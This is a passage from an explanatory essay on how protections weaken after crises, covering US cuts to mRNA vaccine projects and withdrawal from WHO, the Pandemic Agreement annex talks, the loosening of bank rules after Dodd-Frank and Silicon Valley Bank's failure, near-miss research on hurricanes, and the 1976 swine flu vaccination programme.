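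The second Trump administration withdrew funding from vaccine development. In May 2025 HHS cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for work on pandemic flu vaccines. In August it announced that BARDA, its agency for developing defences against pandemics and biological attacks, would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, while allowing a few late-stage projects to finish.

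Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID and flu, and that a single mutation could make them ineffective. He wanted to fund whole-virus vaccines instead. A week later, Jay Bhattacharya, who leads the National Institutes of Health, gave a different reason in the *Washington Post*, writing that the public had not come to trust mRNA technology.

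Many vaccine scientists replied that Kennedy was using the wrong test. Protection against catching COVID does fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasts longer. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID vaccines of all types prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated much more cautiously that the vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths up to late 2024, which is still a very large benefit. Mutations can weaken other vaccines too, and mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to update.

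Bhattacharya's argument is harder to dismiss, because a vaccine doesn't protect people who refuse it. But roughly four in five Americans had taken at least one dose of a COVID vaccine, usually an mRNA vaccine. Distrust among the rest justifies developing an alternative, but it is a weak reason to give up mRNA, the fastest option, before that alternative works.

It is unclear how much COVID contributed to these cuts. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before the pandemic and might have cancelled the projects anyway. But both officials based their case on experience with COVID vaccines. The backlash probably also gave Kennedy the opportunity to cancel the projects, since a Republican president seems unlikely to have chosen him as health secretary in 2019.

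### Leaving the World Health Organization

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. The withdrawal took effect a year later, after almost 78 years of membership. *How Are We Preparing For the Next Pandemic?* (Kandasamy, 2026) quotes the stated reason as "the WHO's failures during the COVID-19 pandemic". In the order, Trump also complained that WHO was open to political influence and that the United States paid far more than China.

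Trump had first tried to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization (WHO) in July 2020, but President Biden cancelled the withdrawal on taking office in January 2021. US membership therefore depended on which party held the White House. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced in February 2025 that his country would leave too, and he also blamed WHO's handling of the pandemic. WHO has lost the United States, usually its largest donor, and American officials no longer have a vote on how it prepares for outbreaks.

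### The dispute over pathogens and vaccines

Trump's order also ended American participation in talks on the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's remaining members adopted in May 2025. The agreement commits countries to cooperate on preventing outbreaks and sharing medical products. Under its text, WHO gains no power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates, though some opponents feared that the agreement would let WHO impose lockdowns.

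The agreement has been held up by its unfinished annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, not by that fear. If a laboratory in a poor country finds a new virus and publishes its genetic sequence, a company abroad can use it to develop a vaccine. By the time the vaccine exists, the country that found the virus has nothing left to bargain with. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples for this reason in 2007. During COVID, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply and poorer ones had to wait.

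Under the agreement, companies that join the system would aim to provide 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests to WHO as they make them, with at least half of that share free. The annex has to settle who must sign up and when. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two competing proposals:

- The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and data. A company would have to accept binding terms before getting access to them.
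- The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with some access routes more open than others. It argues that imposing full obligations at the earliest stage of research could slow science, burden small companies and push users to get their data elsewhere.

The European argument has some force, because a published sequence is easy to copy. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports Pakistan's answer that countries will share quickly and confidently only if they can see what they get in return. A country that expects nothing may not publish the sequence at all.

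This conflict is mainly between countries that expect to supply pathogens and countries where the big manufacturers are based. The governments demanding binding contracts include those of Brazil, China, India and South Africa, which have little in common politically. They want a stronger guarantee of protection, whereas American opponents of mask mandates objected to protection. The dispute has continued without the United States in the negotiations, so American party politics cannot be its main cause, although the US withdrawal leaves a country with a very large drug industry outside the agreement.

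The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned in September 2026 that "ideological polarisation" over access to pathogens threatened to derail the agreement (Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). But even if both sides have hardened their positions, they disagree about who gets vaccines and who pays, practical questions they could settle by compromise.

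WHO's members missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex to the Pandemic Agreement and gave themselves another year. After two weeks of negotiations in November, Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Members now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

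## Industry lobbying and the loosening of bank rules after 2008

The loosening of American bank rules after the 2008 financial crisis was quieter than the campaign against health officials' powers, which many voters supported. Voters were angry at the banks and few wanted weaker rules, but many of the changes came through technical rulemaking that hardly anyone outside the industry followed. According to John Coffee's theory of the regulatory sine curve, named after the wave that rises and falls, financial reform normally follows this course.

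### How the curve works

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) builds on the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a rule costs each of ten big banks $500 million a year and makes a crash less likely, which is worth $100 a year to each of 130 million households. Households gain $13 billion a year in total, and the banks lose $5 billion. But each bank has good reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while few people would spend an afternoon reading a draft rule to save $100.

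A crash upsets this arrangement for a while, and the curve then runs as follows:

1. The public is angry enough to pay attention. A few politicians organise that anger, and Congress passes a law over the industry's objections.
2. The economy recovers and the public loses interest, but the industry keeps its lobbyists.
3. Agencies have to turn the law into detailed rules. The industry presses them to delay or soften the rules, and challenges some of them in court.
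4. Enforcement weakens, sometimes because regulators lose staff or money.
5. Congress repeals or narrows parts of the law.

Coffee's curve starts like Downs's issue-attention cycle, but Downs expected most new programmes to survive, whereas Coffee expects organised opponents to gradually weaken them.

Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others, are especially vulnerable to industry lobbying. Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan". Investors usually support rules against fraud, but they may side with the banks against limits on risky lending, because such limits can reduce credit and employment.

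### Ten crashes since 1720

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, provides the broadest evidence. It covers ten famous booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble in England to the Irish and Spanish crises of the late 2000s. In nearly every case, governments had loosened financial rules or supervision before the crash. Afterwards, voters usually removed the government and its successor tightened the rules, though some of the new rules were undone by the end of the next boom.

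Staffing and budgets followed the same pattern in several countries. The staff of American financial regulators shrank from the early 1990s until the height of the housing boom, when it was back at its mid-1980s level, and grew after 2008. Dagher also used World Bank surveys to track changes in bank regulation within countries, and found that rules tightened more where a crisis had cost taxpayers more. Sweden, which had a banking crisis in the early 1990s, fits the pattern least well. It had deregulated bank lending, but its supervision did not weaken during the boom.

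Dagher chose booms that ended in spectacular crashes, so the paper cannot show how often countries loosen their rules without a crash following, or keep strict rules through a boom. Dagher also acknowledges that staffing is a rough guide to strictness. Ireland's central bank spent more on staff during the country's boom, while the government openly favoured light regulation.

The oldest example, the Bubble Act of 1720, which restricted the creation of new companies, is weaker than it looks. Parliament passed it in June, before share prices collapsed, although both Coffee and Dagher describe it as a response to the crash. The South Sea Company itself supported the act to keep out competitors. The act's repeal in 1825 fits the theory better, since it followed heavy lobbying at the height of the next bubble.

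The cycle also has no fixed length. The Bubble Act lasted a century, and the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks in 1933, lasted 66 years, although regulators had weakened it well before the end. The same 1933 law created federal deposit insurance, which still exists. The curve therefore gives some indication of the direction in which rules tend to move, but little indication of when they will move or which ones will last.

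### Dodd-Frank's unfinished rules

The main American response to the crash was the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. It set stricter standards for large banks, including annual stress tests, in which regulators estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. It also restricted banks' trading, required regulators to control bankers' bonuses, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to police products such as mortgages and credit cards.

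Much of the act instructed agencies to write rules. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, writes that it required 400 rules and that agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Each unwritten rule gave the industry another chance to influence the outcome.

The clearest example is the proposed rules on bankers' bonuses. Before the crash, bankers earned large bonuses for closing deals, even if the deals later lost money. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) reports that Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. In 2011 regulators proposed making large banks hold back part of the bonuses of senior executives and other employees who could cause serious losses. But each bank's board would choose those other employees, so it could leave out the bank's traders. Regulators never adopted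 that version or a 2016 draft that would have delayed 60 percent of top executives' bonuses at the largest banks for four years. The first Trump administration shelved the project. Some agencies revived it in 2024, but it stalled after the Federal Reserve did not join them.

Coffee considers this the most important defeat for the reforms. It is also the best evidence that a change of government was not the only cause, because regulators had already failed to issue the rules during six years under President Obama, who signed the act.

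Companies also used the courts. In 2011 the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors. The court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly analysed the rule's costs and benefits. The decision may not have harmed financial stability, since Coffee thinks the rule would have increased pressure on banks to take risks.

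The Volcker rule, which bars banks from trading securities for their own profit, did not take effect until July 2015. Congress later exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and regulators loosened the rule in 2019. The CFPB was weakened through its leadership and also through its funding, when Congress in 2025 cut the maximum it can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. These changes may matter less for systemic risk than they appear to. Coffee concedes that the trading banned by the Volcker rule did not cause the 2008 crash, and that preventing crashes was never the CFPB's main job.

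### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank applied its stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion, which released about two dozen banks. The change had bipartisan support, including votes from 17 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus. Almost everyone agreed that $50 billion was too low. But if the threshold had grown with the American economy since 2010, it would have reached only about $69 billion by 2018.

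In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for automatically applying stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee warned that year that the new threshold might be too high. Countrywide, the mortgage lender whose loans helped start the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the old threshold and the new one. The law let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for banks above $100 billion, but Coffee expected it to use that power sparingly. In 2019, the Federal Reserve wrote much lighter rules for most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

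In 2015 Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had urged the Senate to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his did not pose a systemic risk. The bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank on March 10. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and the government guaranteed them all to stop the panic from spreading.

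In the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first, and then supervisors who had been slow to see the problems and act on them. He also found that looser rules had lowered standards and that a change in policy had made supervisors less assertive. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent.

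The old rules would have helped Silicon Valley Bank but might not have saved it. The earlier liquidity rule required banks to hold enough assets they could quickly turn into cash, and the review estimated that the bank would have been about 17 percent short in February 2023. That should have forced it to act sooner, but even full compliance could not have covered withdrawals as large as those it faced. Stress tests might also have missed the danger, since the recession scenarios of those years assumed falling interest rates, which make bonds more valuable. Neither the old capital rules nor the new ones counted most of the bank's bond losses, because those losses were on bonds it intended to hold to maturity.

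Barr favoured stricter regulation, so the review's conclusions suited him. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that one member had produced the review without the others. Its criticism of slow supervision is easier to accept than its claim that a change in culture was to blame, because the bank's supervisory record shows the delays, while the claim about culture depends heavily on what staff said afterwards.

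### A failed attempt to raise capital, and then cuts

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and past profits rather than borrowing. If a bank makes $100 of loans using $90 of deposits and $10 of capital, it can lose $8 and still repay its depositors. If it had used $95 of deposits and $5 of capital, the same loss would leave it unable to repay them in full. Banks tend to resist higher capital requirements because capital costs them more than deposits do.

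In July 2023 regulators proposed rules that they estimated would raise requirements for the highest-quality capital by about 16 percent at the affected banks. Most of the plan came from a 2017 international agreement known as the Basel III endgame, but after Silicon Valley Bank failed, regulators extended it to more banks with over $100 billion in assets.

The banks ran a large public campaign against the plan, with television advertisements warning that it would make borrowing more expensive. Some of their allies, such as housing and civil rights groups, had no obvious interest in bank profits but worried about stricter treatment of mortgages. This matches Coffee's observation that easy credit is popular on both the left and the right. Critics also feared that American banks would lose business to foreign rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big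 Bank Capital Rules*. In September 2024 Barr outlined a version that would have raised the biggest banks' capital requirements by 9 percent. Regulators had adopted neither version when the government changed in January 2025, even though a run of banks had failed in the spring of 2023.

The new regulators have mostly moved in the other direction. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) with later decisions.

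| Rule | Latest step | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage rule for the eight most systemically important banks | Final in November 2025, in force since April 2026 | Cuts parent companies' requirements by less than 2 percent |
| Stress tests | Final in September 2026 | Averages results over two years and invites comment on the scenarios and models |
| Basel III endgame, second version | Proposed in March 2026 | Raises the largest banks' requirements by 1.6 percent |
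| Extra capital for the eight most systemically important banks | Proposed in March 2026 | Lowers the average surcharge from 2.7 to 2.3 percent |
| Standard capital rules for most other banks | Proposed in March 2026 | Lowers the risk assigned to some loans |
| Optional leverage rule for small banks | Proposed in late 2025 | Lowers the requirement from 9 to 8 percent of assets |

The Congressional Research Service calculates that the changes together would cut the capital banks must hold by 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank, if regulators adopt the proposals unchanged. The Federal Reserve approved the stress test changes by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). By December 1 it was preparing to finish the Basel rules and the surcharge (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*,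 2026).

Regulators have given reasons with some merit for loosening the rules. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) justifies the March proposals on the grounds that almost two decades have passed since the crisis and parts of the system may need adjusting. The old leverage rule required as much capital against a safe government bond as against a risky loan, so it could discourage banks from trading government bonds. The March package also applies a lesson from Silicon Valley Bank's failure. It would require more banks with over $100 billion in assets to subtract certain unrealised bond losses from their capital, which by itself would raise their requirements by 2.6 percent.

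In October 2025, Bowman, who had replaced Barr as vice chair for supervision that year, told staff that the Federal Reserve would also cut its supervision and regulation division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. If the earlier decline in staff contributed to the slow response at Silicon Valley Bank, this cut could matter as much as the new capital rules.

The size thresholds may rise again. Bautzer (2026) reports in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* that banks want regulators to tie the thresholds to economic growth. Some adjustment is sensible, because inflation alone pushes banks over a fixed limit. But if the $250 billion threshold had grown with the economy since 2018, it would now be around $370 billion, well above the size of Silicon Valley Bank when it failed.

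### How much of the reform is left

The rollback has undone much less of the increase in capital than the list of changes might suggest. One common measure of a bank's capital, the leverage ratio, compares it with the bank's total assets. Another, the risk-based ratio, gives safe assets less weight, so a bank needs less capital for government bonds than for business loans. The figures below come from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve's stress tests.

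| Measure | Around the crisis | Peak | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio, all insured banks | About 8.0% (end of 2007) | About 9.7% (end of 2018) | Just over 9% |
| Risk-based ratio, large banks in the stress tests | 5.5% (early 2009) | 13.4% (end of 2024) | 13.4% |

The 5.5 percent figure exaggerates the improvement because it comes from the middle of the crisis, after large losses, and the definition of capital has since become stricter. The leverage ratio allows a fairer comparison with the years before the crash and shows a smaller gain. The ratio slipped after 2018 mainly because a surge in deposits during the pandemic enlarged banks' balance sheets.

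These figures also predate most of the recent easing. If the large banks cut their capital by 6 percent to match a 6 percent cut in requirements, their ratio would fall from 13.4 to about 12.6 percent, still more than double the 2009 figure. In the terms used for the invented flood budgets, bank capital surged and may now decay somewhat, but it has not fallen below its old level.

Future capital ratios will be harder to interpret because several of the new rules change how banks measure risk. A bank with $12 of capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12 percent. If a new formula lowers the risk-weighted value of the same assets to $94, the ratio rises to 12.8 percent although the bank is no safer. Capital ratios can also omit losses. At the end of 2022 American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on their securities, most of which did not count against regulatory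 capital.

Some protection can also disappear without any change in the rules. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* argues that finance changes faster than regulators can write rules, and that business moves to wherever the rules do not apply. Coffee cites American banks that moved trades in complex contracts to foreign subsidiaries. Lobbying can slow the regulators' response, but they would lag behind even without it.

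### Lobbying, optimism and party

Lobbying is only one possible cause of the loosening. Dagher describes a simpler one, in which voters and politicians honestly come to believe that a crash is less likely. The burden of strict rules then seems to outweigh their benefit, and politicians would relax them even without lobbying. Polls fit this account to some extent, since American support for financial regulation began to decline after 2012 as the economy recovered. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) uses a mathematical model of elections to show that politicians' wish to impress voters can make the swings in regulation larger than they should be.

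Regulators' own beliefs may also matter. In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, James (2022) compares banks with asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money, and argues that the strictness of the new rules depended on what regulators thought regulation was for and on their concern for their reputations.

Optimism explains the broad trend, but it does not easily explain the details. A dispute over who at a bank should count as a risk-taker helped to delay the bonus rules for years. Banks and their trade groups had strong views on that question, but few voters can have had any. Votes in Congress also provide some direct evidence of the industry's influence. House Democrats who had voted for Dodd-Frank were more likely to vote later to weaken it if they had received more money from the financial industry. The industry may have given to members who already agreed with it, so this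 does not prove that the money changed votes.

Party politics matters more for the recent cuts. Both Trump administrations set out to reduce regulation in many industries that had not caused a crisis, so some loosening of bank rules was likely whatever the banks did. The crash may also have contributed indirectly, because it led to a law that Democrats passed with very little Republican support, which gave Republicans a reason to campaign against it. Romano points out that earlier financial laws passed in response to crises typically had broad bipartisan support.

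### Europe's slower retreat

In 2018 Coffee thought that Europe was better protected. The European Union had reformed more slowly than the United States, but had reversed much less. Coffee thought this was because one party can control the American Congress and presidency, so lobbyists need to persuade only its leaders. No party controls the EU, and even the support of the French or German government is not enough to change its laws.

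Rules on bankers' pay support this explanation. Since 2014, the EU has generally limited bonuses to one year's salary, or two with shareholders' approval, while American regulators never finished their own pay rules. After Britain left the EU in 2020, a single parliamentary majority could change the law, and Britain scrapped the cap in October 2023. However, the British government had opposed the cap from the start, so leaving the EU allowed it to act on an existing objection.

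Since then Europe has begun to loosen other rules. The EU has twice postponed its new capital rules for banks' trading, which are now due in January 2027. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed lower capital requirements for some securitisations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell to investors. Britain has delayed its version of the Basel rules until 2027. In October 2025 it cut the time banks must hold back senior managers' bonuses from up to eight years to four. That December the Bank of England lowered its estimate of the capital the banking system needs from about 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets, its first reduction since the crisis.

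Most of the EU's changes are delays or proposals, so Coffee was right that it would move more slowly. But Coffee also suggested that Europe might be at an earlier point on the same curve, and recent events make that more likely. European and British officials have justified the delays partly by the need to see what the United States does, so that their banks do not face stricter rules than American competitors. A divided political system offers little protection against that argument, because American lobbyists who win at home can weaken European rules without persuading anyone in Brussels.

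### Should crisis laws expire?

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School thinks the problem is often the original laws, rather than the rollback that Coffee criticizes. She argues, much as Birkland does about the Patriot Act, that legislators in a crisis pass old proposals before anyone understands what went wrong. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals of 2002, did nothing obvious to help banks withstand the crash six years later. Dodd-Frank ran to 848 pages but left out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies that needed a huge rescue in 2008.

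*The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* offers some support, finding that financial laws prompted by crises have much larger effects than other financial laws but often pass without a hearing on the bill and under rules that restrict amendments. This is a good reason to expect more mistakes, although it does not show that the laws did more harm than good. International regulators had more time but did no better. Romano notes that the Basel rules in force before 2008, which they negotiated over several years, encouraged banks to hold large amounts of mortgages.

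Romano proposes a sunset clause, under which a crisis law would expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed it. A panel of independent experts would first assess whether the law had worked, and Congress would then have to vote. One precedent is the USA Patriot Act. Blackman (2011), in *Regulating After Crises*, praises its sunset clauses for making Congress reconsider some of the act's most disputed powers away from the panic that followed September 11.

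Other critics think small banks suffered for the mistakes of large ones. The Cato Institute's *Handicapping Financial Reform* cites the many North Carolina banks that closed after Dodd-Frank. An essay in Law & Liberty argues that big firms also help write crisis laws, presenting their own methods as best practice and their rivals' as shoddy. If so, lobbying shapes these laws from the start, which weakens Coffee's claim that the public briefly overpowers the industry.

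Small banks have fewer employees to share the work of compliance, but they were disappearing long before 2010. The number of insured American banks and savings institutions fell by about 3.2 percent a year from 1984 to 2010, and by about 3.8 percent a year from 2010 to 2024. Dodd-Frank may explain some of that small acceleration. Very few new banks opened after the crash, but Federal Reserve economists estimated that at least three-quarters of the decline in openings would have happened without new regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made banking less profitable.

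Coffee agrees that rushed laws contain errors, but says they are usually corrected quickly because the industry has a strong incentive to demand it. For instance, regulators relaxed an expensive auditing requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley within about five years. Coffee also expects the industry to capture any review, so that useful rules would expire along with the bad ones. Romano answers that the auditing rule took eight years and an act of Congress to fix even partly. She also argues that Coffee cannot claim both that agencies correct bad rules and that the industry controls those agencies.

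Both claims can be true, however, because an industry that fights every costly rule will get rid of some bad ones along with some good ones. Romano's stronger objection is that banks sometimes face organised opponents. Unions, pension funds and trial lawyers lobby too, and nine of the fifteen largest campaign donors between 1989 and 2014 were unions. But unions care about many other issues, and, as Romano says of business lobbying, totals like these do not show how much anyone spent on a particular rule.

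Automatic expiry would also favour a law's opponents. Under Romano's timetable, Dodd-Frank would have come up for renewal in 2015 or 2016, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and could have ended it by doing nothing. Even laws with little opposition can lapse this way, as parts of the pandemic preparedness act did in 2023. A compulsory review followed by a public vote would keep much of the benefit of automatic expiry with less of this risk, provided the law stayed in force if Congress failed to act.

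Coffee would prefer a law creating a small, permanent expert body, funded by the industry, to guard against systemic risk. It would comment publicly on every proposed change and perhaps have the power to delay a weak rule for up to a year. Its members would choose their own successors, which would stop a new president from simply filling it with allies but would also make it hard for voters to remove members who were wrong. Congress could still abolish the body, but it would have to act openly.

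## When a threat turns out milder than feared

Protection can weaken without any lobbying when a feared danger does little harm. Suppose forecasters warn a city about a severe storm, and the storm floods almost nothing. Residents can't tell why from the dry streets alone. The storm may have been weaker than forecast, which would be a reason to prepare less for the next one. The sea wall may have kept the water out, which would be a reason to maintain it. Or the wind may have turned an hour before landfall, in which case the city was lucky and needs a higher wall.

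When a greatly feared threat does little harm, voters may overlook what the precautions achieved and even blame officials for taking them.

### Why the same escape reassures one person and alarms another

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck or defence, did not. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, argues that safety professionals treat near misses as warnings because they know roughly how many occur for each accident, so they expect accidents to become more common when near misses do. Most other people don't know that ratio, so they take each near miss as evidence that accidents are rare.

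The formula from the flood insurance studies can illustrate this. Two residents of a hypothetical coastal town both expect one dangerous storm every 20 years, and both think the levee has a 50 percent chance of holding against it. Each therefore estimates the yearly flood risk at 2.5 percent. The next year a dangerous storm arrives, and the water stops just below the top of the levee.

The first resident is an engineer who is sure that the levee had an even chance of failing, so she attributes the escape to luck. She is less sure how often such storms come, and starts with α = 1 and β = 19. After one storm in one year, her estimate of the yearly chance of such a storm rises from 1/20 to 2/21. Her neighbour trusts the weather records but is unsure how likely the levee is to fail, and starts with α = 1 and β = 1. Because the levee held, his estimate of the chance that it fails drops from 1/2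 to 1/3.

| | Yearly chance of a dangerous storm | Chance that the levee fails in one | Yearly chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both residents, before the storm | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| The engineer, who credits luck | 9.5% | 50% | 4.8% |
| Her neighbour, who credits the levee | 5% | 33% | 1.7% |

Neither resident has made a mistake. A third resident, unsure about both the storms and the levee, would end up at 3.2 percent, a little more worried than before, because the storm was a surprise. If the town got a dangerous storm every other year, one more would barely change anyone's estimate of how often they come. The harmless outcome would then count for more, and the same resident would end up less worried.

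The neighbour does make a mistake if he now votes to stop maintaining the levee. His 1.7 percent risk is for the levee in its present condition, so it isn't a reason to let the levee decay.

Safety professionals can also misjudge near misses. Sandman points out that after an accident, investigators nearly always find earlier near misses that somebody ignored, but they rarely count the near misses that no accident followed. In the autumn of 2014, airlines removed several passengers who had flu-like symptoms and some connection to Africa. All of them had tested negative for Ebola when Sandman wrote, and most experts called the incidents false alarms. If one traveller had infected a planeload of people, the same incidents would have looked like missed warnings.

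### The hurricane experiments

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested which interpretation people tend to choose. Their first study asked participants to imagine they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and had to decide whether to buy flood insurance. The roughly 100 participants were a mix of MBA students and people with a particular interest in risk, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). One group heard nothing about past storms, another heard about a near miss the year before, and a third about near misses in each of the past three seasons.

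People who had heard about near misses were less likely to buy insurance. This was also true of the participants whom Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes as experts in risk analysis and natural disasters.

In the second study, Dillon and colleagues told participants the probability that the hurricane would cause damage, varied that probability, and asked them to decide whether to evacuate. Near-miss information still had what the researchers call a strong effect. This is harder to defend as sensible updating. The neighbour in the levee example learned something about the levee, but a person who already knows the odds of damage learns much less from hearing that earlier storms did none. In *Close encounters*, Dillon suggests that near misses change how dangerous the event feels more than how likely it seems.

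The effect depends on whether people see a near miss as a disaster avoided, which Dillon calls "resilient", or as a disaster that almost happened, which Dillon calls "vulnerable". People are more likely to protect themselves when a description draws attention to the harm a storm nearly caused than when it presents a clean escape. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that a clean escape made people more optimistic in general, and that this optimism helped explain why they took fewer precautions. Their general willingness to take risks did not change.

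According to Sandman's summary of this research, people who hear about a vulnerable near miss, the frightening kind, take about as many precautions as people who hear nothing. Hearing about one cancels the false reassurance but doesn't add caution, unless the event is as terrifying as Three Mile Island was.

This may help explain why flood insurance purchases rose even in towns that only saw a flood on local television. Residents there had escaped the flood but had seen what it did to others.

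All of these experiments used imaginary storms, but *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) studied a real one. In 2019 the researchers telephoned 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida while Dorian, which peaked as a Category 5 hurricane, was approaching. It never made landfall there. A few months later they questioned 255 of the same people again. The average score for worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4. The perceived chance of a flood, the expected repair bill and concern about the consequences did not change significantly.

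That is a small drop, and the near miss may not have caused it. People are bound to worry more with a hurricane offshore than on an ordinary day months later, and nobody had measured their worry before Dorian formed. The sample was also older and richer than the coastal population, and only 12 percent of those contacted for the first survey answered. Near misses probably reassure people, but the effect may be much weaker on households facing a real storm than on people reading about one in a questionnaire.

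Other research suggests that the effect depends on what people went through. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that residents who had escaped serious damage tended to assume the aftershocks would spare them too. Small precautions may also make people feel too safe. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* surveyed residents of Florida and Texas over five years and found that few had flood insurance or had strengthened their homes against storms. The study suggests that adapting to the threat may lower people's sense of personal risk and leave them less prepared.

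### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976 an influenza virus resembling the 1918 pandemic strain infected more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom died. The virus was spreading from person to person, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it.

David Sencer, then director of the CDC, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, give the fullest inside account in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They write that officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished making that year's supply. Manufacturers usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, and if they did so, they could not start again for several months.

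CDC proposed to buy enough vaccine for the whole population, arguing in a memo that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". CDC compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 and deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but an aide in the health department raised 1918 in a note to the White House. President Ford then announced the programme himself, alongside the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. Congress approved $137 million. Newspapers wrongly reported the cost as $1.9 billion, the size of the whole spending bill, and that figure persisted.

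The programme soon ran into trouble. In January, before the outbreak, CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines, but an official in the Surgeon General's office had sent it back with the note "This is not a problem." A few months later, the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government took on their legal liability. The government agreed, but the public concluded that something was wrong with the vaccine. Then three elderly people died after getting their shots at the same clinic. Investigators found no sign that the vaccine was responsible, but the deaths received heavy coverage.

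Health workers still vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, roughly a fifth of the country. CDC's system for monitoring side effects then began to detect cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Most patients recover, but some die. CDC now puts the added risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 450 cases in all. Swine flu still showed no sign of spreading, and officials suspended the programme on December 16. It never resumed for swine flu. In February 1977 the new health secretary restarted ordinary flu vaccination for people at high risk, and dismissed Sencer.

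Sencer and Millar say that the government was right to put protection first. As the men in charge, they were likely to defend the decision, but the figures give them some support. The 1957 pandemic killed about 116,000 Americans, or 67 in every 100,000. A vaccine that halved such a toll would save about 33 lives for each extra case of Guillain-Barré. A 3 percent chance of such a pandemic would therefore have been enough for the expected lives saved to match the expected cases of the syndrome, most of which were not fatal.

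The better criticism is that making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions. Officials had to order vaccine in the spring because of the roosters, but they did not have to use it in the autumn. One member of CDC's advisory committee wanted to stockpile it until the virus reappeared. Officials feared that an epidemic would spread faster than they could vaccinate, with some reason, since at the speed they achieved they would have needed about 24 weeks to vaccinate half the population. But as months went by without a case, the chance of a pandemic fell while the risk of rare side effects did not. In June 1977 congressional auditors recommended that the health department decide in advance when it would formally reconsider any such programme.

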